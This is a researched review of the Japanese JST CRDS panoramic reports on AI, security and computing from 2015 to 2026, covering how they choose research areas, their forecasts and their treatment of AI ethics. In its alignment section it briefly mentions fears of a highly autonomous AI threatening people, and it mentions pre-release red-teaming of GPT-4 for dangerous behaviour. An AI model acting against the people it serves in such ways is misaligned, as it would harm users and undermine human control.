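# The JST CRDS panoramic reports on systems and information science: what they said about AI and about Japan, 2015 to 2026

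## What are these reports, and how are they made?

The panoramic reports (研究開発の俯瞰報告書) survey scientific research to help Japan decide what research to support. The Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS) publishes them. CRDS is a think tank inside the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a national agency that funds research. It writes a separate report for each large field of science, dividing the field into a few categories and those into research areas, usually several dozen in all. For each area, the report describes what it covers, where the research is heading and how Japan compares with other countries.

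The volumes on systems and information science cover artificial intelligence, robotics, computer security and computer architecture, and some editions also cover networks and mathematics. CRDS published one edition in 2013 and has published seven since 2015. Because the editions follow much the same plan, together they record what Japanese specialists believed about AI and about Japan when each was written.

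CRDS opened in July 2003. Its slide presentation about the newest edition, *俯瞰報告書2026 システム・情報科学技術分野について* (2026), describes CRDS's job as surveying, analysing and making proposals on national science policy from a neutral position. Neutral here probably means neutral between research topics. JST pays for research, and its programmes are among the users that CRDS lists, so these reports are unlikely to argue that Japan needs less research.

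The first chapter of *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 情報科学技術分野（2015年）* (2015), that year's information science volume, explains why CRDS surveys whole fields. Science has split into such narrow specialities that the whole has become hard to see, which is a problem for researchers and for officials who have to design measures that turn scientific results into something society values. CRDS therefore treats broad conversations across a field as a necessary step before recommending anything. It repeated the passage almost word for word in *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 システム・情報科学技術分野（2021年）* (2021).

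CRDS writes the reports mainly for policymakers, but it hoped researchers would also use the 2021 edition to see where their own work fits and to find partners in other fields. It named politicians, civil servants, company staff, teachers and students as intended readers too.

In 2015 CRDS divided science into five fields and planned to revise each report about every two years. By 2021 there were four fields: environment and energy, systems and information science, nanotechnology and materials, and life science and clinical medicine. *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 統合版（2021年）* (2021) lists 133 research areas across the four fields, 36 of them in systems and information science. The systems and information volumes are the main source for CRDS's view of AI, but the other volumes also cover some AI research. For example, AI for drug discovery is under life science, and materials informatics (the use of data methods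 to find new materials) is under nanotechnology.

### The editions

CRDS treated systems science and information science as separate fields until 2015, with a unit for each. In a note dated 1 April 2015, the centre's director, Hiroyuki Yoshikawa, announced that the two units had just merged. He argued that applying technology to society means joining the physical world to the online one, and that neither discipline could do this alone. The old units had already prepared their reports, so the 2015 edition came out in two volumes, the second of which was *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 システム科学技術分野（2015年）* (2015). CRDS published the first joint report, *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 システム・情報科学技術分野（2017年）* (2017), in March 2017.

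| Edition | Date | Document code | Categories | Research areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, information science | April 2015 (director's note) | CRDS-FY2015-FR-04 | 13 | 91 |
| 2015, systems science | 2015 | CRDS-FY2015-FR-06 | – | – |
| 2017 | March 2017 | CRDS-FY2016-FR-04 | 6 | at least 36 |
| 2019 | March 2019 | CRDS-FY2018-FR-02 | 4 | 33 |
| 2021 | March 2021 | CRDS-FY2020-FR-02 | 5 | 36 |
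| 2023 | March 2023 | CRDS-FY2022-FR-04 | 7 | 52 |
| 2024 | September 2024 | CRDS-FY2024-FR-03 | 7 | 52 |
| 2026 | December 2025 to March 2026 | one per part, e.g. CRDS-FR-S500-202601 | 6 | 38 |

The codes follow the Japanese fiscal year, which runs from April to March, so a report from March 2017 has 2016 in its code. The bookmarks in the 2017 file list 36 areas under five categories and none under the sixth, social system design, so the full total may be higher. CRDS's *Panoramic View Report* (2024) gives 52 areas. The 2026 presentation gives 53 in the heading of its slide on that edition, but the items on the slide add up to 52.

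Changes in the last column mostly reflect what CRDS chose to cover, not how much research was going on. The count fell from 91 to about 36 after 2015 mostly because CRDS decided to stop writing chapters on established disciplines. It rose to 52 in 2023 largely because CRDS added two categories, "communication and networks" and "mathematical sciences", which account for 14 areas in the 2024 list. CRDS's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 システム・情報科学技術分野（2023年）* (2023) attributed the additions to progress in optical and mobile communication, hopes for new network designs, and growing attention to mathematics as a foundation of computing.

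The number of areas fell to 38 because CRDS reorganized them. CRDS's *Overview Report* (2025), the English summary of the 2026 edition, explains that the category of social system science was removed and its five areas were moved under AI and computing architecture. For example, mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good joint outcome, now belongs to an AI area on how people and machines live together. In robotics, CRDS dropped five headings that sorted robots by use (industrial, service, disaster response, infrastructure maintenance and farming) and added one on robot intelligence, though work on robots for those uses presumably continues in Japan.

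The 2026 edition also has no single publication date. The English summary dates from December 2025 and the printed book from March 2026. In between, CRDS scheduled the chapters for separate release online. The web page for the chapter on numerical and data analysis (*数値解析・データ解析*) has its own permanent identifier and a space for a revision history. CRDS can now update one area without redoing the rest. This is useful for a fast-moving subject like AI, but it will make later comparisons harder because two chapters of the same edition may describe different years.

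### Choosing what to survey

Every edition starts from a map with two layers. The lower "base layer" contains established disciplines such as software, devices and basic theory. The upper "strategic layer" (CRDS calls it the "emerging layer" in English) contains areas that CRDS considers important for Japan now.

The 2015 volume explains most explicitly where the base layer came from. CRDS derived nine disciplines, including artificial intelligence, from how academic societies in Japan and abroad organise themselves. In principle, these disciplines do not overlap and together cover everything. CRDS placed four newer concepts above them: big data, security, the linking of physical objects to networks, and "wisdom computing", its own name for people and machines creating knowledge together. These concepts overlap, and CRDS did not try to separate them strictly. The chapters cover 64 areas in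 the base layer and 27 in the upper layer. Only the 27 are comparable to the 36 or more areas in the 2017 volume, so the strategic part of the survey was larger in 2017.

From 2017, only the upper, strategic layer got chapters. CRDS reasoned that a basic technology rarely produces much social value alone and has to be combined with others, a system design and a business model. It placed research on such combinations in the strategic layer. CRDS's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 システム・情報科学技術分野（2019年）* (2019) lists mathematics among the 20 themes Japan should promote, but notes that it has no chapter because it belongs to the base layer, and mathematics got its own category only four years later.

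In 2017 CRDS chose areas for the strategic layer by working down from the government's vision of "Society 5.0", a society that uses data and connected machines to solve its problems. It asked what role information technology should play in that vision, turned the role into concrete goals, and picked the research needed to reach them. The 2019 edition introduced three named criteria for choosing areas, and their wording has been stable since 2021.

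For the 2026 edition, CRDS lays the procedure out in three steps:

1. Collect a pool of candidate technologies. Some come from lists by outside research firms, organisations and academic societies. Others are topics that CRDS staff picked up in interviews with experts, and CRDS's own specially appointed fellows give advice.
2. Judge the candidates against the three criteria.
   - *Emerging technology*: is it novel, and are expectations of it rising fast?
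   - *Social demand and vision*: does it fit what society is asking for and what the government has set out as its vision?
   - *Social impact*: could it change how people live and work, alter the structure of industry, or help with social problems?
3. Fix the list of research areas, and group them into categories.

These are matters of judgement, and the slide gives no weights or cut-off scores. Two of the criteria also bias the result in a predictable way. The first favours rising expectations, so a fashionable technology has an advantage over an equally useful one that nobody is excited about. The second brings in government policy at the start, so when a panoramic report and a government plan later agree on what matters, this criterion explains some of that agreement.

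### Who writes them

CRDS staff write the reports. Aoki (2019), a staff member, described how that year's edition was made in *Panoramic view of the systems and information science and technology field*. The systems and information unit classified research areas by social demands, social visions and technology trends, chose the 20 priority themes, and wrote the text. To make the report convincing, the unit asked outside experts for input and held repeated discussions with them. Aoki's account describes what the unit was trying to do and does not test whether the method worked.

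In the acknowledgements of the 2023 edition, CRDS thanks its specially appointed fellows for advice on the overall map and the choice of categories. A head for each category then helped to settle the areas inside it. Outside experts helped to analyse each area's current state and problems and to compare it internationally.

The names in the 2024 edition put some numbers on this. CRDS credits 25 people as its makers: 13 fellows, one of them senior, and 12 specially appointed fellows. The last group is not really separate from the outside experts. Hajime Asama, for example, is a specially appointed fellow, a University of Tokyo professor and the head of the robotics category. CRDS lists 12 contributors for robotics, Asama included, of whom ten work at universities and two at public research institutes. None works for a company, which is a little surprising for a field in which Japanese manufacturers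 have been so prominent. (The AI list does include a researcher from the electronics company NEC.)

A survey of this much science needs specialists, but a robotics professor who helps describe the state of Japanese robotics is describing colleagues and perhaps competitors for the same grants. The 2024 edition added counts of papers and patents, which readers can compare with the experts' opinions.

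### Where the reports go

CRDS uses its panoramic reports partly as a basis for strategic proposals (戦略プロポーザル). Each proposal is a separate publication that recommends a research programme on one theme. It describes the problem, the questions researchers should work on, and how to organise the effort.

The step between the two is a short list of priority themes in each report. The list had 20 themes in 2019, 21 in 2021, 11 in both 2023 and 2024, and 10 in 2026. CRDS draws them from the surveyed areas by asking how each could help Japan compete, and it discusses the choice with experts from outside the unit.

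A priority theme can take years to become a strategic proposal. Cognitive security, which means protecting people's thinking and decisions from harmful information such as phishing and fakes, was already a priority theme in 2021, but the strategic proposal on it came out in fiscal 2025. CRDS also revises old proposals. As of May 2026, it was reworking a fiscal 2022 proposal on trust to account for newer AI risks.

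CRDS's chart of its work shows reports and proposals going to the Cabinet Office's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, to ministries and funding agencies, and to JST. The chart ends with the government's Basic Plan for science and technology, individual policies and funding programmes. This is the intended use, and the documented contacts are more modest. A Cabinet Office evaluation file on the AIP project, a government research programme on AI, big data and cybersecurity, included the summary of the 2015 edition. The education and science ministry's information committee received CRDS material in January 2024 and again on 12 May 2026, when the presentation on the new edition was item 7 among the reference papers.

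This does not prove that the reports influenced policy. A reference paper shows that committee members were given the document, but they may not have read it. Even a close match between a report and a later policy would be weak evidence of influence, because CRDS picks its areas partly to fit the government's existing vision. Stronger evidence would be a plan or budget request that cites a report in support of a choice the government had not already made.

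## How did their account of machine learning and AI change?

In 2015 AI was one of nine disciplines in the base layer of CRDS's map. It had no category in 2017, but by 2026 CRDS had arranged the whole field around it.

### AI's place on the map

The 2015 AI chapter opens with a third AI boom that had definitely arrived. CRDS sorted the best-known systems into four types:

- *Search AI* looks through many options for a good one, as chess programs do.
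- *Knowledge AI* draws on stored text. The example was Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.
- *Measurement AI* works from sensors, like the Roomba vacuum cleaner or Google's self-driving car.
- *Integrated AI* combines the other three, mostly in intelligent robots.

The types overlap, and CRDS conceded that Watson could also count as integrated. The chapter then covers eight areas: search and games, machine learning, ontologies and linked data, web intelligence, intelligent robotics, integrated AI, general AI, and cognitive science. CRDS treated general AI, which would not be limited to set problems and might even be conscious, as a long-term research topic.

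Big data had its own chapter, with eleven themes ranging from database engines to copyright. Under the data analysis theme, CRDS recounted the story of deep learning from the beginning, as it had about 150 pages earlier in the AI chapter.

In 2017 CRDS dropped the AI chapter, along with the rest of the base layer, and split the subject among other categories. It put machine learning, image analysis and language processing under "big data", cognitive science under "wisdom computing", and cognitive developmental robotics (building robots to study how minds develop) under robotics. In 2019 it created a joint category, "AI and big data", which lasted through the 2024 edition.

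By 2024 the joint category had nine areas, several of which had appeared under the same names in 2021. The 2026 edition has six areas, in a category called "AI".

| Area in 2024 | What it covers | Closest area in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI for perception and motion | Recognising images and video, controlling movement | AI models |
| AI for language and knowledge | Analysing and producing text, organising knowledge | AI models |
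| Agent technology | AI that decides and acts by itself, alone or with others | Human-AI symbiosis models |
| AI software engineering | Building AI systems efficiently and safely | AI risk countermeasures |
| Human-AI collaboration and decision support | Helping people and groups choose between options | Human-AI symbiosis models |
| AI and data-driven problem solving | Using AI to change industry, social systems and science | AI transformation of science, industry and social systems |
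| Computational brain science | Studying the brain as an information processor | Understanding human intelligence |
| Cognitive developmental robotics | Studying mental development with robots and simulations | Understanding human intelligence |
| AI in society | Effects on people, ethics, law | AI in society |

The pairings in the last column follow from the topics CRDS lists under each 2026 area. The pairing for decision support is the least certain.

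Machine learning is missing from the 2024 list. CRDS explained that it no longer worked as a separate heading because nearly all of the nine areas depend on it. According to CRDS's 2026 edition, recognising images, understanding language and planning movement were separate fields with separate methods until the 2010s. In the 2020s they merged around one kind of model, and CRDS merged the areas too, under the new heading "AI models". JST CRDS's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 論文・特許データ分析（2025年）* (2025), a companion volume of paper and patent counts, had already used that heading.

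The names of the priority themes are a rough measure of how far AI had spread by then. Two of the 20 themes in 2019 had "AI" in their names, one of the 11 in 2023, and five of the 10 in 2026. Some of the increase is probably relabelling, since research on computer hardware attracts more attention when it is called "AI computing".

### Deep learning in 2015

The 2015 machine-learning chapter starts with early AI researchers' attempts to write down rules. This worked for problems that people solve consciously, because people can describe the steps, but it mostly failed for things people do without thinking, such as recognising a face. Machine learning avoids this difficulty by having the computer find the rule from examples. To build a spam filter, for instance, one supplies emails already marked as spam or not spam.

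Deep learning is machine learning with large neural networks of many layers. CRDS named three strengths:

1. *Learned representations.* Specialists used to decide which features of the data a program should look at, such as the edges in a picture. A deep network works out useful features during training.
2. *Multitask learning.* Related tasks can share the layers near the input and branch into separate layers near the output. A task with little data then benefits from the data of its neighbours.
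3. *Multimodal learning.* The network can also branch at the input, so that text and video enter separately and meet in shared layers.

As evidence, CRDS gave results from ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs labelled photographs using 1,000 categories. A program was counted as correct if any of its five guesses for a photograph was the right label. CRDS continued the series of results in the 2026 edition.

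| Year | Winner's error rate | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28% | 2015 |
| 2011 | 26% | 2015 |
| 2012 | 16% | 2015 |
| 2013 | 11% | 2015 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 2015 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 2026 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 2026 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 2026 |

Trained humans got 5.1% wrong. The error rate fell from 26% to 16% in 2012, when a team under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network. The runners-up stayed at 26%. The 2026 edition gives 17% for that year's winner. The task changed a little from year to year, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the 2012 drop is too large for that to explain.

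In the 2015 report, CRDS was unusually frank about how unsettled deep learning was. Techniques that seemed essential in 2012 had gone out of fashion by 2013, and CRDS concluded that it could not yet assume anything about the method. It was more worried in the big data chapter, where it pointed out that the results depended on accumulated know-how, huge datasets and a lot of computing, and that no theory guaranteed that training had found the best solution, or even a good one. Both accounts were reasonable, but deep learning spread without such a theory, and CRDS still listed the lack of an explanation as a research problem ten years later.

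### Two forecasts about Go

The 2015 volume contains two forecasts of when computers would beat the best human Go players, and they disagree.

The first is in the area on games. Go has about 10^360 possible games, against 10^120 for chess, so a program cannot search it in the same way. The best programs of the time used Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many random games from a given position and prefers the moves that win most often. These programs had reached the level of a strong amateur and could beat a top professional only with a head start of four stones. CRDS judged that the method needed one or two further breakthroughs, and expected computers to win in ten-odd years. It suggested a national project to reach that goal within ten years.

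The second forecast, in brackets a few pages later in the area on machine learning, was that computers seemed certain to surpass the best humans at both shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within a few years.

In March 2016, about eleven months after the volume was finished, AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, and combined tree search with deep neural networks. The games forecast was right that tree search needed a breakthrough, and the next area in the book covered that breakthrough, deep neural networks. In the big data chapter, CRDS described DeepMind as a firm of just 75 people with no particular industrial achievements, for which Google had reportedly paid more than $500 million.

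Presumably different specialists supplied the two forecasts, each reasoning from the tools they knew, and nobody made them agree. This is a normal hazard of a book with 91 areas, and a statement about what CRDS expected in 2015 can be true but misleading unless it names the chapter. The two forecasts don't show that the machine-learning specialists were better forecasters, because their remark came with no argument about Go. The forecast in the games area came with reasons and was wrong by about a decade. A careful reader in 2015 could have learned from the pair that well-informed people disagreed about the date by a factor of three or more, which would have been lost if an editor had removed the contradiction.

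### When foundation models arrived

A foundation model is a very large neural network that developers train once on a large amount of varied data and then use for many different tasks. Generative AI such as ChatGPT runs on these models. In the 2026 edition, CRDS explains how they came about roughly as follows.

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a network built on a mechanism called attention. For each word in a text, attention calculates how much every other word matters to it, so the network can connect words that are far apart. Training data was the next obstacle, because people had to label most of it by hand. The 2015 machine-learning chapter had predicted that the supply of such data would decide who succeeded. Self-supervised learning removed the labelling step by taking the right answers from the text itself. Google trained BERT (2018) to fill in words hidden in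 ordinary text, and OpenAI trained its GPT models to predict the next word.

After that, models grew quickly, from BERT's 340 million parameters (the adjustable values in the network) to GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020. That year OpenAI reported a "scaling law", which says that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its developers increase computing power, data and the number of parameters. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without further training. For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI added two steps to make the answers useful and decent. It trained the model on good sample answers, then had people rank several answers to the same question and trained the model to produce the kind they preferred.

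Two of the strengths listed in 2015, multitask and multimodal learning, almost define a foundation model. The 2015 report did not say that larger models would let users describe a task in words, making separate branches for each task unnecessary.

The panoramic reports took up these ideas in stages. In March 2021 CRDS listed deep generative models and world models among the keywords for perception and motion. The list did not include foundation models, a term that researchers at Stanford University introduced that August. The executive summary of the 2023 edition, published in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, mentions neither foundation models nor generative AI. By July 2023 CRDS had put both terms in the subtitle of a separate report on AI research. The 2024 edition introduces foundation models in its first paragraph on AI.

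The summaries may make CRDS look slower than it was. The 2024 overview cites a web page accessed on 1 February 2023, so some of the text was probably already in the 2023 edition. A summary also has to cover robots, networks and mathematics. Still, a busy official who read only the summary in 2023 would have missed the largest change in the field.

### Their limits, and the "next-generation AI model"

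In 2019 CRDS had instead expected the next step to be "integrated AI", which would combine learning from data with logical reasoning over symbols. It reasoned that the second AI boom had used rules written by people and the third had used learning from data. In 2020 it turned this idea into a strategic proposal for "fourth-generation AI".

Then foundation models arrived, and they were mostly much larger versions of third-generation AI. JST CRDS's *人工知能研究の新潮流2025* (2025), a companion report on AI research, calls them generation 3.5 for that reason. The label describes their design accurately, but it also reserves the name "fourth generation" for the AI that CRDS had predicted. Perception and language did merge, as CRDS had hoped, but inside very large transformers that owed little to symbolic reasoning.

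In the 2024 edition, CRDS called this a "brute-force approach" that seemed to be heading away from human intelligence, since people develop without masses of training examples and adapt what they learn to new situations. It saw promise in two ideas from the study of people. One is a dual-process model, with a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. The other is a developmental model, in which a robot learns through its body by reducing the gap between what it predicts and what it senses. The comparison with people is a weaker argument than it looks, because a difference from human intelligence matters only if it prevents AI from doing something important.

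CRDS's March 2024 proposal on the "next-generation AI model" listed four weaknesses of foundation models: they use too many resources, cannot act well in the physical world, make errors of logic and fact, and are not safe or reliable enough. It recommended that Japan pursue several approaches at once and look for ways to combine them, instead of relying on one. CRDS added that no one could yet explain why foundation models perform as well as they do.

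The complaint about logic became outdated first. In September 2024, the same month the 2024 edition came out, OpenAI released o1, a model with stronger logical reasoning. The 2026 edition lists "reasoning models" first among ten current topics in model design. The list also includes robot foundation models, more efficient architectures and model safety, so each of the four weaknesses has become a topic of research on foundation models themselves. CRDS still covers the search for other designs in a section on new kinds of AI model. It also describes the next-generation model more broadly than before, and now begins by asking what sort of AI people and society should want.

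### The three currents

CRDS also changed how it grouped AI research by purpose. In 2024 CRDS saw two currents, "fourth-generation AI" with five of the nine areas and "trustworthy AI" with the other four. A few months later JST CRDS described three:

- *New AI principles.* This is the oldest current, the effort to make AI more accurate and more capable. It includes research on why foundation models work and on what might follow them.
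- *Response to AI risk.* This covers research to make AI meet society's demands, and it grew once people were using AI widely enough to be harmed by it.
- *AI transforming other fields.* CRDS wrote this as "AI × ○○", with the circles standing for any field. The main example is science, where AI generates and searches through huge numbers of hypotheses and robots run the experiments to test them.

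The third current began as part of the second. In 2024 "AI and data-driven problem solving" was one of the four areas under trustworthy AI, where it fit awkwardly because the work is mainly about getting more out of AI. CRDS had already described the idea in 2021, when it wrote of AI that would change industry, social systems and science, and that might lead to discoveries beyond the limits of human thinking.

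The same companion report said that a fourth AI boom had begun. In September 2024, CRDS had still described the current boom as the third. Interest and funding had collapsed after each of the first two booms, but CRDS argued that the third had led directly into the fourth because generative AI attracted so many ordinary users. The numbering is a convention, and one could just as well describe a single boom that began around 2012 and has not ended.

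### The "intelligence revolution"

The three currents concern research on AI. For the 2026 edition CRDS went further and described all of information technology in terms of AI. CRDS argues that generative AI has begun an "intelligence revolution" (知能革命) in human intellectual work, comparable to the earlier information revolution. That one led to a society in which people share and use information. This one is supposed to lead to an "AI-symbiotic society", in which people and AI create things together. (In the English summary CRDS has "knowledge revolution", but 知能 means intelligence.)

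Three trends make up the revolution. The first is that AI becomes *autonomous, physical and general*, meaning that it acts without step-by-step instructions, it enters robots and drones, and one system handles many kinds of task. The second is *AI transformation and the response to multi-layered risks*, which covers changes to research, education, creative work and business, and the dangers they bring. The third is the *AI infrastructure* that supports the other two. CRDS doubts that computing can keep using more and more power, and calls for designs that save energy by relying on approximate answers, which are often all AI needs.

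CRDS organised the 2021, 2023 and 2024 editions around connecting everything digitally, making everything smart and keeping technology in line with society's demands. AI was important to these themes, but networks and sensors could have covered much of them without it. In the 2026 edition, all three trends have AI in their names. The case for calling AI a revolution rests on a diagram that plots growing social impact, without units, against time up to 2040. This judgement about the future is probably sound, but the diagram gives readers no way to check it.

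Accounts of AI date quickly, sometimes before CRDS can publish them. CRDS had written that Chinese models were not necessarily spreading outside China. Just before the text went to press in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1, and CRDS had to add a footnote saying that events had contradicted this statement.

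## How did they treat security and AI's effects on society?

The 2015 report covered AI's effects on society in a short remark at the end of the AI chapter's introduction. CRDS wrote that AI was approaching human intelligence on limited problems and that it was time to discuss how AI relates to people and organisations. It expected a growing need to design AI with ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) in mind.

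The chapter on wisdom computing covered ELSI in a little more detail. CRDS divided wisdom computing into six areas, including ELSI, and held a workshop where information scientists and researchers from the humanities and social sciences collected the issues. But the chapter has sections only on media, platforms and communities. The communities section mentions a few of the issues, such as who owns the knowledge a crowd produces and who is responsible for it.

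The tone on privacy in 2015 varied by chapter. The big data chapter has one section on analysing data without exposing individuals and another on privacy in general. In the machine-learning area, CRDS predicted that if privacy caused trouble in one country, data collection would move to another with fewer barriers. It added that people object less when a machine handles their data than when a person does, and gave the advertisements in Gmail as an example.

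### From resilience to trust

Security was one of the four concepts in the upper layer of the 2015 map. In the overview, CRDS described it as resilience, saying that designers should build it into social systems from the start and that operators should watch for anomalies to stop damage from spreading. The security chapter was more conventional, and its seven areas included cryptography, identity checks, cyberattack detection, and digital forensics (recovering evidence from computers).

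In 2019, CRDS put security under social system science rather than making it one of the four categories. It called the topic "cyber-physical security", which covers devices, systems and information, together with the laws and trained people needed to protect them. This was close to the 2015 idea that security is a property of a whole social system.

CRDS then gave security its own category, "security and trust". This category was in place by 2021, since the only categories CRDS added in 2023 were networks and mathematics.

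In the 2026 presentation, CRDS defines security as defence against attack and trust as the building of confidence. Encrypting a contract, for example, stops a thief from reading it, while an electronic signature lets the other party be sure who signed it. CRDS applies the distinction at four levels:

| Level | Security | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Protecting hardware and connected objects | Protected areas inside a processor |
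| Systems | Stopping malware and intruders | Confidence in how a system behaves |
| Information | Privacy, AI security, encryption that resists quantum computers | Services that vouch for data, shared data spaces |
| People and society | Cognitive security, security tools that people can actually use | How trust forms and lasts |

Cognitive security is in the bottom row because the weak point is a person's thinking. CRDS had already listed fake news in the 2019 edition as a reason to support people's decision-making, but it placed the problem under AI and big data. In its fiscal 2025 strategic proposal, CRDS treats it as a matter of defence. Reports of phishing in Japan rose from 1.2 million in 2023 to about 1.71 million in 2024. False calls for rescue hampered the emergency services after the Noto Peninsula earthquake, and a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed share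 prices down.

Current defences mostly try to stop harmful information before anyone sees it. CRDS wants research on what can be done at the moment people receive it and afterwards. The work would start with a map of the habits of thought that attackers exploit, which researchers would use to design defences and to predict new kinds of attack. (Attackers could presumably use the map too.)

The goal is "autonomous decision-making", which CRDS defines as decisions in which malicious or biased information does not lead people to results they do not want. This definition works well for phishing, because victims do not want to lose their savings, but less well for opinion manipulation, because a voter fully persuaded by propaganda may be happy with the result. Someone would then have to decide which information counts as biased, which is more a political question than a technical one.

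### The 2024 chapter on AI in society

By 2024 ELSI had grown from a remark into a chapter of about 21 pages, JST CRDS's *社会におけるAI* (2024). It divides the work into four activities:

1. *Finding the issues and setting goals.* This covers the worries people have about AI and the principles that governments, companies and academic societies wrote in response.
2. *Designing institutions.* The topics here are regulation, company governance, data protection and copyright.
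3. *Developing technology.* Some goals need new methods, for example to make a system fair or to analyse data without revealing it.
4. *Following the interaction between AI and society.* AI changes society, the changed society asks for new AI, and not everyone can keep up.

The fourth part is the least developed. Its main example is a 2013 forecast from Oxford University that about 47% of American workers had jobs at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. It doesn't compare the forecast with what happened to those jobs over the next eleven years, which would have been useful.

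For the first part, JST CRDS took a list of 16 issues from a 2020 article by the computer scientist Hiroshi Nakagawa, who had compiled it from the main sets of AI principles. The issues are human control of AI, human rights, fairness, transparency, accountability, trust, misuse, privacy, AI agents, safety, the UN's development goals, education, monopoly and international cooperation, military use, AI's legal status, and well-being.

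Most entries are a single sentence about what AI should be or do. The first is that humans must be able to control AI. The entry on agents is the most dated, since it covers only software that manages a user's personal data. The chapter is more useful on accountability. The usual Japanese translation means "responsibility to explain", so people may think an explanation is enough, but the English word also includes bearing the legal or financial consequences.

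Principles this general are easy to agree on. UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted a set in 2021 even though it rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Concrete cases are harder. JST CRDS cites the Moral Machine experiment, in which 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. People in individualistic cultures were more inclined to save the larger group, and people in very unequal societies gave more weight to social status. Even general principles are hard to agree on for military use, and CRDS found that almost none of the guidelines discussed it in depth.

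ChatGPT then brought new worries, which the chapter sets out in a separate table of 18 issues in five groups:

| Group | Issues |
|---|---|
| Training a model | Copyright, privacy, use of power and water, harmful work for people who clean the data |
| Deliberate abuse | Help with making drugs and weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, harmful content |
| Mistaken use | Hallucination (false output that sounds right), treating AI as a person, leaks of confidential input |
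| Effects on society | AI output flooding the internet, bias, education, creative work, democracy, jobs |
| AI that does not exist yet | Unexpected behaviour by more autonomous systems |

### Alignment, AGI and superintelligence

The last row of that table has two sentences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence (AI that surpasses people). These topics come up again in three paragraphs on alignment, which means bringing AI into line with the values of people and society.

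In those paragraphs, JST CRDS traces alignment to the fear that a highly autonomous AI could threaten people. Such an AI would have to act on values that people cannot always put into words. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which CRDS credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The AI infers what people value from what they do. CRDS notes that researchers now also use "alignment" for problems with existing systems, and mentions the outside specialists who looked for dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. It names Anthropic and the British company Conjecture as firms built around alignment research, and mentions a workshop that Conjecture held with the Japanese company Araya in January 2023.

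All of this takes up about half a page, while methods for computing with private data get about two pages. Later, among the research challenges, CRDS says in one sentence that alignment of generative AI will be important, but doesn't suggest what to study. This is very little for something CRDS calls a core concept in the technical response to generative AI. The passage's age partly explains this. CRDS consulted the web pages it cites on alignment in May 2023, so the passage was probably more than a year old when the edition came out.

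### Trustworthy AI as engineering

The reports cover how to make ordinary AI products reliable in much more detail. AI software engineering was a priority theme as early as 2019 and became part of the line of research that CRDS calls trustworthy AI.

JST CRDS's *AIリスク対策技術* (2026), the new edition's chapter on countermeasures to AI risk, explains that the usual quality checks fail for machine-learning systems because their rules come from examples, not from a programmer. Engineers normally divide software into parts, test each part, and then test larger and larger combinations. In a machine-learning system, one extra training example can affect the behaviour of the whole, so the system may not work well even if each part does.

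According to JST CRDS, how much this matters for a product depends on how serious a mistake would be, how directly the AI's output decides what happens, and how hard it is to control the surroundings. A machine that reads addresses on letters makes fairly harmless mistakes in a predictable setting, while a self-driving car can kill someone and may encounter road conditions its designers didn't anticipate.

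Japan produced two sets of guidelines for such products. The QA4AI consortium, formed in April 2018 to work on quality assurance for AI, published its guideline in May 2019. Its checklists fall under five headings: data integrity, model robustness, the quality of the whole system, the agility of the development process, and customer expectations. The last is presumably included because any statistical system will disappoint a customer who expects perfect answers. QA4AI also gives advice for particular products, and added advice on large language models in 2024.

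The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, followed in June 2020 with a guideline that connects three levels of quality. Internal quality covers things like the training data, external quality is how well the AI component performs, and quality in use is what the finished product does for its users. A developer can start from what users need and work back to requirements for the data.

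JST CRDS regards the two guidelines as complementary and reports that they have led to quality management in industry. Showing that they also make products safer would require a comparison of failure rates.

Car makers have gone further than most. Their older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers breakdowns, but an AI can misread a road when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, a standard from 2022, therefore has engineers search for unknown dangerous situations, test them, and make them harmless. This is sensible, though nobody can be sure how many unknown situations remain.

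Explanation and fairness are technical problems too. There are two main ways to make a system explainable:

- *Add an explanation to a black box.* A simpler model can imitate the system as a whole, or a tool can pick out the inputs that mattered most for one decision.
- *Start with a readable model.* A decision tree, for example, is easy to follow, and researchers try to make it more accurate.

Explanations of the first kind are approximations, and JST CRDS warns that a developer could use one to make an unfair system look fair. Deleting race and sex from the data is not enough to make a system fair, because other details, such as an address, may reveal them. Developers also have to choose a definition of fairness, such as equal treatment of groups or of similar individuals. The two can lead to different results, and applying either usually lowers accuracy. Software can measure fairness under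 either definition, but it cannot determine which one a hiring system should meet.

### Rules from above and below

In the 2024 edition, JST CRDS contrasts these guidelines with the approach in Europe and the United States, where governments start from principles and work down to practice. It says companies and researchers in Japan work up from practice instead.

Europe's AI Act, passed in May 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as general social scoring. High-risk uses, such as hiring and border control, must first pass an assessment, and the makers of chatbots and deepfakes must tell people they are dealing with AI or its output. In the United States, the standards institute NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It advises organisations on how to identify, measure and manage risks, and on who should oversee this work.

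The contrast between the United States and Japan is too simple. The American framework is voluntary, and NIST revised it after two rounds of public comment. In the same chapter, CRDS describes almost the reverse pattern for the earlier ethical principles, with companies and non-profits leading in the United States and academic societies and the government leading in Japan. Engineering guidelines also exist outside Japan. The 2026 chapter mentions one from Google DeepMind in 2018 and a detailed one from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation in 2021.

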